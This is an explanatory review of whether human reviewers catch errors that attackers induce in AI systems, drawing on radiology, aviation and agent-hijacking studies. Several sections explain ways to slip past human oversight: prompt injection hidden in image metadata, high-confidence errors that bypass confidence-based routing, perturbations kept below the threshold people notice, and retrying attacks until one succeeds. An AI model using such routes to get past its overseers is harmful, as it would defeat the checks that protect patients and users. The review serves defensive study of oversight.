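# Can human supervisors catch errors that adversaries deliberately induce in AI systems?

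## What a human reviewer of an attacked AI system has to notice

Many AI systems have a human supervisor whose job is to stop their mistakes. For example, a radiologist confirms or rejects the findings of image-reading software, and a driver watches the road while the car steers itself. Some mistakes are ordinary errors, which nobody set out to cause. Others are induced errors, which an attacker causes by altering the input, the training data, a sensor signal or text that the system reads. An organisation that counts on its supervisors to stop induced errors as well is using them as a security control, a measure to prevent, detect or limit an attack. How well this works depends on what the supervisors can notice.

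A radiologist may search a chest CT scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, after a decision aid (a system that recommends or warns while a person makes the final decision) has found no clot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced such an aid. In ordinary use, the radiologists agreed with the aid 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. A good aid should produce high agreement, but the 97% could also include cases where radiologists had stopped looking hard at scans the aid had cleared. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other evidence.

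Suppose someone altered this scan on its way to the aid, and the patient does have a clot. The radiologist has three separate things to notice: that the image differs from the one the scanner produced, that the aid's answer is wrong, and that somebody is attacking the hospital.

A reviewer can easily notice that the AI's output is wrong, that its input looks strange, or that someone may be attacking the system, without noticing the other two. A radiologist who sees a clot that the AI missed overrules it and the patient gets treatment, but the error looks like any other software miss, and the attacker can move on to the next patient. A radiologist who sees a strange texture in the image may blame the scanner and order a new scan, without knowing the right diagnosis or suspecting anyone. A radiologist may also suspect an attack first, for example after a warning from the hospital's IT department.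 Every scan from that day is then in doubt, even though none looks odd.

How well a radiologist can catch an attack by looking at the image depends on what the attack changed. If the anatomy looks the same as before, experts may easily notice that the AI's answer contradicts what they see, but a change to the anatomy itself can mislead both the expert and the AI. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* before testing radiologists on mammograms. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays so that AI classifiers changed their answers, then had a clinician assess the images. The clinical reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in a test with one disease and for 73.8% in a test with several. In those cases, a reader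 who works out the diagnosis independently has a fair chance of seeing that the AI is wrong. In the remaining quarter of the several-disease images, the clinical reading changed too, so a reviewer could no longer correct the AI from the image alone. The assessment apparently rests on a single clinician, who was judging diagnoses and not looking for tampering.

An attack can fool both the human reviewer and the AI. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues misled both radiologists and a screening AI with altered CT scans, and the radiologists reported almost nothing abnormal until they learned of the attack. More recent evidence concerns entirely synthetic X-rays rather than altered scans. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 41% of 17 radiologists spotted AI-generated images when asked only whether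 anything seemed unusual. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they sorted real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75%. The first percentage is of radiologists and the second is of sorting decisions, so the difference between them does not measure how much a warning helps. The results do show that whether radiologists can spot a fake is a separate question from whether they do so during other work.

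### Four routes to an induced error

The scan is an example of an altered input. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes inputs that stay close to the original by some measure but make the model predict an answer the attacker chose. A small change computed to make a model go wrong is called an adversarial perturbation. The reviewer sees the altered input next to the wrong output, but may notice nothing wrong with the input. Other alterations are easy to see, such as a sticker on a road sign, though a passer-by would probably take it for vandalism.

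An attacker who poisons training data inserts or changes some of the examples from which the model learns, long before a reviewer sees its output. NIST distinguishes targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen cases, from a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when an input carries a particular pattern. A backdoor's pattern has to be in the input, where a reviewer could find it, but in targeted poisoning the input can be clean, and then the only clue is the wrong answer.

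Spoofing means sending a false signal that a sensor or navigation system accepts as real. When a ship is spoofed, for instance, its electronic chart can look normal to the officer but show the wrong position. The software may be working as designed, but with false data. To catch the error, the officer needs a source the attacker does not control, such as a lighthouse, a depth reading or a second instrument.

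In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides text instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the underlying weakness is that trusted instructions are not clearly separated from untrusted data. An AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks for a user) can therefore end up following instructions in an email it was only meant to summarise. In cancer imaging, the hidden instruction can be in the image or in its metadata, according to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), and a clinician has little reason to read metadata. The reviewer typically gets a fluent answer or a finished task. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable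 Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users of agents tend to see only the final response, which may contain no trace of the attack.

Not every type of attack gives the reviewer all three of the radiologist's chances to notice something wrong. With targeted poisoning or spoofing, a wrong output may be the only sign the reviewer can see. An agent compromised by prompt injection may show its user a correct-looking summary while the wrong action happens elsewhere.

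### What the attacker gets to choose

Ordinary errors tend to occur on inputs a model handles poorly, such as blurred scans, rare diseases or unusual weather. People who work with a system for a while can learn to recognize these cases, and a difficult case is itself a reason to look twice. But an attacker can induce an error in an easy case. Mirsky and colleagues list reasons someone might want a particular patient to have a particular false finding, including insurance fraud, sabotaging research and removing a political candidate, and none of these requires a scan that was already hard to read.

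The attacker also chooses the wrong answer and when it appears, which might be during a busy night shift or after a long run of correct answers. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four AI models on short clips of surgical video and could push them towards both missing bleeding that was there and reporting bleeding that was not. Some ordinary errors are absurd and so easy to notice, but an attacker can choose a believable one, and "no finding" is among the most believable results in radiology.

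Induced errors are not necessarily harder to catch than errors a model makes on its own. A model's own errors may well fall on cases that the human also finds hard, so both get them wrong. If an attacker induces an error on an easy case, a human who looks at the case will probably know the right answer. Most of the X-rays in Pal and colleagues' study are of this sort, since the attack changed the machine's answer but not the clinical picture. An attacker without fine control over the result may also produce an answer so strange that anyone would question it. We cannot determine by reasoning alone which of these effects is larger, and the balance presumably varies from task to task.

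Repeated attempts help the attacker. In experiments CAISI published in January 2025, on an agent built with an October 2024 model, the average success rate across five hijacking tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Newer models are still vulnerable. CAISI's 2026 follow-up, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, covers more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

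Those experiments had no human reviewer, but the same arithmetic applies to one. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten induced errors, and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who makes ten attempts then has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of getting at least one past the reviewer. This assumes that the reviewer treats each caught error as an isolated fault. If the reviewer instead recognises the first caught error as an attack, and someone shuts the attacker out, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through. The probability then drops to 10%, even though the reviewer is no better at spotting errors.

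### Measuring what a reviewer catches

"Nine in ten" is a hit rate, the share of tampered or wrong cases that a reviewer flags. On its own it means little, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. One also needs the false alarm rate, the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

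d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula is based on a model in which every case raises some suspicion in the reviewer, bad cases raise more on average than sound ones, and the reviewer flags a case when suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of case, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell bad cases from sound ones.

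In an invented example, a reviewer reads 1,000 scans, of which 20 are tampered. The reviewer flags 16 of the 20 and also 98 of the 980 sound ones, which gives a hit rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A second reviewer, who flags scans more readily, catches almost 95% of the tampered scans but also flags 30% of the sound ones. This reviewer's d′ is also about 2.1, so they are no better at telling tampered scans from sound ones, and their extra hits come with about 200 more false alarms. Someone who flags 80% of all scans at random would match the first reviewer's hit rate but have a d′ of zero.

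The share of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence, the share of all reviewed cases that are tampered or wrong. In the example, prevalence is 2%, and 16 of the first reviewer's 114 flags are correct, or 14%. If prevalence fell to one scan in a thousand, with the same hit and false alarm rates, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A hospital that investigated every flag would soon lose patience with that reviewer, even though the reviewer was no worse at detecting tampered scans. Nobody can say with confidence which prevalence is realistic. Zhang and colleagues note that there is little evidence about how common prompt injection is in practice, and unnoticed attacks go unrecorded.

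Experiments usually set the prevalence of bad cases far higher than in practice, because otherwise participants would see very few. In the study that RSNA publicised, half of the X-rays were fake. With that split, a radiologist who flags 75% of the fakes and 25% of the real images (d′ about 1.3) has an accuracy of 75%, but so does one who flags 95% of the fakes and 45% of the real images (d′ about 1.8). In a hospital, where nearly all images are real, the second radiologist would flag almost half of them.

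### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether people catch induced errors more or less often than ordinary ones, an experimenter would give the same reviewers a mix of correct answers, ordinary errors and induced errors on the same task. The two kinds of error should match in how far the AI's answer is from the truth, how confident the AI appears, and how hard the case is for a person without the AI. Reviewers would judge separately whether the input looks altered, whether the AI is wrong and whether they would report an attack, so that noticing one of these is not counted as noticing another. Only some reviewers would know beforehand that attacks were possible.

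Matching stops the attacker from choosing an easy case or a believable answer, and much of the danger may come from that freedom to choose. A matched experiment can show whether tampering in itself makes an error easier or harder to catch. Measuring how much protection a reviewer gives would also require a version in which the attacker chooses freely but has a limited number of attempts.

Each of the studies above covers only part of this problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed radiologists using a real aid with no attackers, and Zhang and colleagues attacked AI models without testing a human reviewer. The clinician in the chest X-ray study assessed altered images but did not supervise the AI's answers.

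Few studies of attacks on AI systems also study people. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, started from a public list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, from 2021 to 2025. A keyword search for terms such as "trust" and "perception" left 5,719. They then compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related themes and checked the results by hand, which left 9 papers that dealt meaningfully with human factors, about 0.1% of the list. They placed none of the nine under effects on decisions or human-in-the-loop analysis, the two themes closest to the radiologist's situation. The filter may have missed papers that tested people but said little about it in the abstract, and such a list is unlikely to include research on pilots or ships' officers with spoofed instruments. Even if the true count were several times higher, it would still be very small. The field's scope may be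 part of the reason. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, but researchers would need to compare induced errors with those failures.

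## Whether reviewers check the AI at all

People who work with a reliable automated system often stop checking it properly and miss its errors. Researchers have studied this for decades, at first mostly in aviation. Their experiments had no attackers, so they give a baseline for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers miss when nobody has tried to hide them.

This research deals with automation bias, which affects decisions, and complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. For example, a complacent control-room operator might stop looking at gauges that have always stayed in range. Both are closely tied to attention, which people tend to shift away from anything that seems to run well on its own. Having other work makes this worse, but *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review that found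 automation bias even in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer in images.

If an AI system is right 99 times out of 100, a busy person may sensibly check only some of its answers. But an attack can make the system much less reliable from one hour to the next, and a person who doesn't know about the attack will keep checking at the old rate.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down a different engine from the one on fire. Seventy-five percent of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, a pilot flying on autopilot may overlook a slow drift in altitude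 that the altimeter plainly shows.

An attacker can make software report a tumour that isn't there, hoping for a commission error, or overlook a real one, hoping for an omission error. Most of the experiments below measure commission errors, which are easier to study because the researcher can give wrong advice and count how many people follow it. We know less about what happens when an attacker suppresses a warning.

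Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Making people look at the evidence could help with the weak form but not the strong one. Both forms require the evidence to be available, so a ship's officer who believes instruments that have all been spoofed is not showing automation bias.

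### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm went off, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair while keeping up with two small side tasks. An automated aid named the cause for 42 of the students, who could check its diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, usually two to four. The researchers had trained the students at length, told them the aid was not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

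After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 43% of the students who had the aid followed that diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. It made no significant difference whether the aid only named the fault, also recommended what to do, or carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed it.

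Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other seven had left out some of those readings. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people make a check without taking in the result.

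In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers tested this by stopping the simulation right after the decision and asking what the student had seen. Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the real flow was much lower. The fifth student knew about all the contradicting information but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

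These numbers are small, but they matter for anyone who uses human review as a security control. Organisations often keep records showing that a reviewer opened the file and clicked "approve". Most of the students in the first experiment who made the mistake would have passed an audit of such records.

The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis from a diagnostic aid varies a lot, even on similar tasks. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier studies with this kind of simulation in which it ranged from 21% to 75%. In their own second experiment, it was 20% among students who had never seen the aid fail, and 4.5% (two out of 44) among those who had seen it give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. An attacker would therefore do best against reviewers who have never seen the system fail.

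People also seem to check less when checking takes more effort. While the aid was still working correctly, students completed about 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex, which they could verify only by intervening in the system and watching what happened. The difference is modest, but these were motivated students in a laboratory. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. An attacker may be able to choose an error that takes a lot of effort to check, which is true of only some ordinary errors.

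### Quick judgements with an AI adviser

The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments had hours of training, unlike most people who use AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it.

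Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving a recommendation. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong, so changing an answer was often a good idea and the 23% is not an error rate. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a middling background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but their measure counts good and bad changes alike, so it can't show who relied on the AI too much.

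Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring an error rate. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier trials in which the AI was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to know it, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. The rates were probably higher among people who started out right, because those whose first answer was already wrong had nothing to switch.

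Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training made them better at judging when to trust an AI, though they acknowledge that their data can't prove it. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In the practice rounds, the cadets also identified aircraft correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice.

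The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). Relying on test results is normally sensible, but people who rely on good results from before an attack will trust a system too much when it is under attack.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was wrong half the time. Participants with AI guidance agreed with it on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong.

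People agreed with wrong guidance 45% of the time, but they would have given some of those wrong answers anyway. In an earlier study without guidance, people got about 67% of such faces right. At that rate, they would have agreed with the wrong guidance by coincidence on about 13 faces out of 40. The wrong guidance therefore seems to have caused about five more errors, and the right guidance led to about four more correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 66%, no different from accuracy without guidance.

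We can use the same numbers to measure how well people told good guidance from bad. If we count an answer that contradicts the guidance as a flag, participants flagged 55% of the wrong guidance and 24% of the right guidance, which gives a d′ of about 0.85. This is clearly better than chance, but far below the d′ of 2.1 in the invented scan-reader example. Guidance labelled as human had much the same effect as guidance labelled as AI. But among participants whose guidance was labelled as AI, those with warmer attitudes to AI did worse, and there was no such pattern in the group with human-labelled guidance.

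### Wrong advice planted in medical cases

One might hope that experts do better, because they can usually work out the answer themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Their task was to assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the following 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

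| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of practice on average, got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) also reports that radiologists took less time per mammogram as the experiment went on. They may have been checking less or getting used to the software.

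The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions can raise a reader's score, so radiologists working alone might have scored below 80%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, a high error rate. But it is hard to say which way a more realistic error rate would push the result. Readers who see many wrong suggestions have more chances to become suspicious, so they might trust a better system even more.

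*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Incorrect AI recommendations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than with no advice, while correct ones greatly improved their chance of making the right decision.

More recent trials use large language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes a plausible worry that people trust this advice more because it can sound more certain than it should, though the studies it covers did not test this directly. In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared doctors who received erroneous advice from a language model with doctors who received error-free advice. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, diagnostic accuracy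 was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower in the group with erroneous advice. For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. Accuracy fell even though all the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, gives a more hopeful picture of how doctors use such advice. Researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. They could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which suggests that the doctors were still doing their own reasoning. However, the analysis did not test whether doctors caught errors. A doctor could write a note that looked independent and still have missed a mistake in the chatbot's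 summary.

In the experiments with planted errors, the researchers did part of an attacker's job by deciding which answers would be wrong. Dratsch and colleagues, like Manzey and colleagues, also had the aid give a run of correct answers first, which an attacker could achieve by waiting. The researchers were not limited to cases that a real AI finds difficult. But they did not alter the mammograms, so the evidence for the right answer was still there for anyone who looked, and they did not tailor their errors to what a particular reviewer tended to miss.

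A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion next to an intact mammogram cannot tell whether it came from a researcher, a software fault or an attacker. So it seems reasonable to expect similar miss rates for induced errors that are equally believable and leave the evidence intact. But these experiments compared only wrong advice with right advice, not induced errors with ordinary ones, so they cannot show which kind of error people catch more often.

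### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Wrong advice was common in many of these experiments. Attacks are probably rare in most workplaces, and people are worse at finding rare things.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. The effect also occurs in professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these mammograms, compared with 12% in a laboratory session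 where half of the cases had cancer.

There are two main explanations. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner, so they may never look at the part of the image that matters. They also demand stronger evidence before saying "yes", because they have learned that "no" is nearly always correct.

Signal detection theory shows how much this second change can reduce detection. The first invented scan reader, with a d′ of 2.12, flagged 80% of tampered scans and 10% of sound ones. Suppose that, after months of finding nothing, this reader raises their threshold until they flag only 1% of sound scans. With the same d′, they now flag 42% of tampered ones. Most of their colleagues would say the reader had improved, because false alarms had become rare.

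Attacks will probably be rare among the cases reviewers see, because an attacker often needs only a few successes and every additional attempt risks discovery. Someone who wants a false finding in one patient's scan has no reason to alter thousands of others. But a criminal who sends the same malicious document to many companies' AI assistants may not care how many people notice, and a reviewer who sees many copies is more likely to detect the attack.

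The low-prevalence effect also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Suppose an AI is wrong on 3% of scans, and an attacker has tampered with one scan in 10,000. A radiologist who looks for wrong answers will find some every week, and this practice may help them notice the one the attacker caused. A radiologist who looks for signs of tampering could work for years without finding any. The effect should be a bigger problem for spotting tampered inputs than for spotting wrong answers.

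This may not apply to AI advice, because most of the research on rare targets is about searching images. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one were no more likely to follow it than students who had seen five, and if anything were less likely. The groups were small, though, and 20 correct diagnoses in one afternoon are a poor substitute for months of uneventful work.

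### Errors that never reach a reviewer

So far, the reviewer has been able to look at each case. Many organisations cannot review every case, so they use confidence-based routing, in which the AI handles high-confidence cases and a person reviews the rest. The model produces a confidence score with each answer, and the system compares that score to a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, an answer with a score of 0.95 goes through automatically, and one with a score of 0.6 goes to a reviewer.

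This makes good use of people's time if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The chance of catching an error is then the product of two probabilities:

P(caught) = P(sent to a reviewer) × P(flagged by the reviewer, if sent)

Suppose an AI gets 300 of 10,000 cases wrong. It sends a reviewer its 1,000 least confident answers, which include 250 of the errors. If the reviewer flags 80% of the errors they see, they catch 200, or two thirds of the total, after looking at a tenth of the cases.

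If an attacker induces an error with a confidence score of 0.99, the first probability is zero, so the product is zero however good the reviewer is. Attackers can do this because the model computes its confidence from the same input as its answer. If someone has altered the input, the score is no more trustworthy than the answer. A poisoned model can also give wrong answers with high confidence. Ordinary errors can score highly too, as 50 of them do in this example, but an attacker can aim for high confidence.

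An attacker could also do the opposite and make the AI unsure about many sound cases, so that reviewers have too much to read. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied both problems in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. The systems they studied learn which cases to leave to a main model and which to send to one of several experts, who may be people or other models. They showed that adversarial perturbations can change where a case goes, and developed a training method that made the routing much more robust in their experiments while still working well on unaltered inputs. This helps the right cases reach the reviewer, who still has to notice what is wrong with them.

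A simpler precaution is to send reviewers a random sample of the confident answers as well. An attacker cannot avoid the sample by raising the AI's confidence. With a 5% sample and a reviewer who flags 80% of the errors they see, each confident induced error has a 4% chance of being caught. That is very little protection against a single attack, but over 20 independent attempts the chance of catching at least one is about 56%. The real chance may well be lower, because nearly all the sampled answers will be correct, and reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong tend to look less carefully.

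## Whether people can see that an input has been altered

A reviewer who does look at a case may notice something odd about the input, such as a faint double edge around the eyes in a passport photo. Researchers who develop attacks often describe their changes as imperceptible, but few have checked this with human viewers.

The experiments in this section compare altered inputs with unaltered ones, so they measure how well people detect tampering, but not whether people catch induced errors more often than ordinary ones. In most of them, people knew they were looking for altered images and had nothing else to do, so the results probably overstate what participants would notice during routine work.

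### How small a change goes unseen

A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and each usually runs from 0 to 255. Researchers often limit an adversarial perturbation with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any of these numbers may change. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th number, the rule is:

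max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The budget applies to each number separately, so an attacker may change all 150,528 numbers in an image of 224 by 224 pixels at once. A change of eight steps is about 3% of the full range, which is hard to see in a single pixel. But the values of two neighbouring pixels can shift in opposite directions and end up 16 steps further apart, which can look like grain across a clear sky.

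Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how large an alteration must be before people notice it. Each of 330 participants judged 50 images, consisting of ten bird photographs in five versions: the original and four altered with ε of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw one heavily altered image and one barely altered image, each next to an unaltered one. They almost always missed the smallest changes. They identified altered images most of the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

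Four in five of the images were altered, which may have encouraged participants to answer "altered" when in doubt. That could raise the hit rate for perturbations of every size, but it can't explain why the rate rose so steeply as the perturbations got larger, so participants were seeing the larger ones.

An attacker who wants to avoid notice would therefore stay near 1/255, which is enough to make an ordinary model fail. In the same paper, a standard image-recognition network (ResNet-50) named the right bird species for 73.7% of unaltered photographs and 0.15% of those altered with ε = 1/255.

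Adversarial training, in which a model learns from both altered and normal images, makes such small changes less effective. One network that Redgrave and Czajka trained this way was right 42.7% of the time at 1/255, and its accuracy did not fall to 5.0% until 8/255, where most people could see the noise. Training a model to resist attacks can therefore make the attacks that still work easier for people to spot. However, this network was right on only 52.3% of unaltered photographs, a much lower share than the ordinary network, and changes of 1/255, which people almost always missed, still lowered its accuracy by nearly ten percentage points.

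Redgrave and Czajka argue that when adversarial noise of size 8/255 makes a model fail, even untrained operators could usually identify the cause. That seems too optimistic, because their participants had just seen what this kind of noise looks like. An operator who had never heard of adversarial perturbations would probably blame the camera.

### With and without the original

People find changes more easily if they can compare an image with its original. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much this helps in *Hide and Seek*, using images from 20 published attacks. Computer science students completed 1,526 questionnaires, each with about 20 images or pairs of images. Some students saw the original next to the altered version and said whether the two looked identical. Others judged whether single images looked suspicious, either with three clean images from the same collection for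 reference or with no reference.

| What the student could compare the image with | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Three clean images of the same kind | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

Liu and colleagues had expected the students without a reference to do worst. These students instead caught more altered images than the students who had clean examples, so the researchers rejected the idea that people unfamiliar with a dataset are easier to fool. But the students without a reference also flagged nearly twice as many unaltered images. The d′ values, calculated here from the overall rates, suggest that they were slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones and more inclined to flag both.

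Seeing the original image helped students most when an attack changed the look of the whole picture. When the attack applied an Instagram-style colour filter, students noticed it 98.6% of the time if they could see the original, but less than 40% of the time if they couldn't, since many normal photographs have such filters. Students noticed small patches stuck onto an image in every condition, at average rates of about 90%. For one of the other attacks, they flagged no more than a third of the altered images in any condition. Without the original, they flagged 32.6% of these images, not far above the 23.7% of clean images they flagged by mistake.

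In Liu and colleagues' study, students with clean examples flagged only 49% of the images from attacks that added faint noise, many of which had a budget of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants caught over 80% at the same budget. Part of the difference may be that some of the attacks in Liu and colleagues' study used the smallest change that would work, well below the budget. The students also spent only about three seconds on each image, and Redgrave and Czajka had shown their participants what the noise looked like.

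How often students flagged unaltered images depended heavily on the type of image. The false alarm rate stayed below 5.5% in every condition for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, but reached 48.8% for tiny pictures of digits on busy coloured backgrounds when students had no reference. A reviewer who works with blurry or heavily compressed images will see many oddities that no attacker caused.

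Liu and colleagues first tried to run the study with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers answered "different" about half the time, whether the two images were identical or completely unrelated. They were apparently clicking at random, so the results above apply to people who make at least some effort.

People detect tampering best when they have a trustworthy original, but then a computer can compare the two files and find even the smallest change to a single pixel. Human inspection matters more when there is no original, and people are much worse at detecting tampering in that case.

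### Changes that look natural

Some attackers ignore the perturbation budget and make large changes that look natural, such as recolouring a wall that could plausibly have been any colour. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six such attacks with 346 people. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

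A small study may find no significant difference between real and altered images only because it had too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. They counted an attack as imperceptible only if the test showed that the average ratings of real and altered images were within 0.2 points of each other.

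None of the six attacks produced images that were rated nearly as high as real photographs. Images from the least noticeable attack had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs shown alongside them. For the most noticeable attack, the averages were −1.69 and 1.03. Earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible, often without asking any human viewers.

The two attacks whose images looked most real to participants also fooled the model least often, on 8% and 14% of photographs, while the most noticeable attack fooled it on 92%. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that how often an attack fools the model is not correlated with how hard it is for people to notice. Their numbers look more like a trade-off, though six attacks are too few to settle this. A trade-off would be good news for anyone relying on human review.

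However, the researchers attacked a model trained to resist small perturbations. They acknowledge that this may have forced the attacks to make more obvious changes than an ordinary model would require. The same attacks might therefore look natural when aimed at a less resistant model.

The subtler attacks also made people doubt real photographs, because people who know there are good fakes among the images look harder at all of them and trust them less. Real photographs had average ratings of 0.59 and 0.72 in the two experiments with subtler attacks, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the other four. Participants also took longer, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19.

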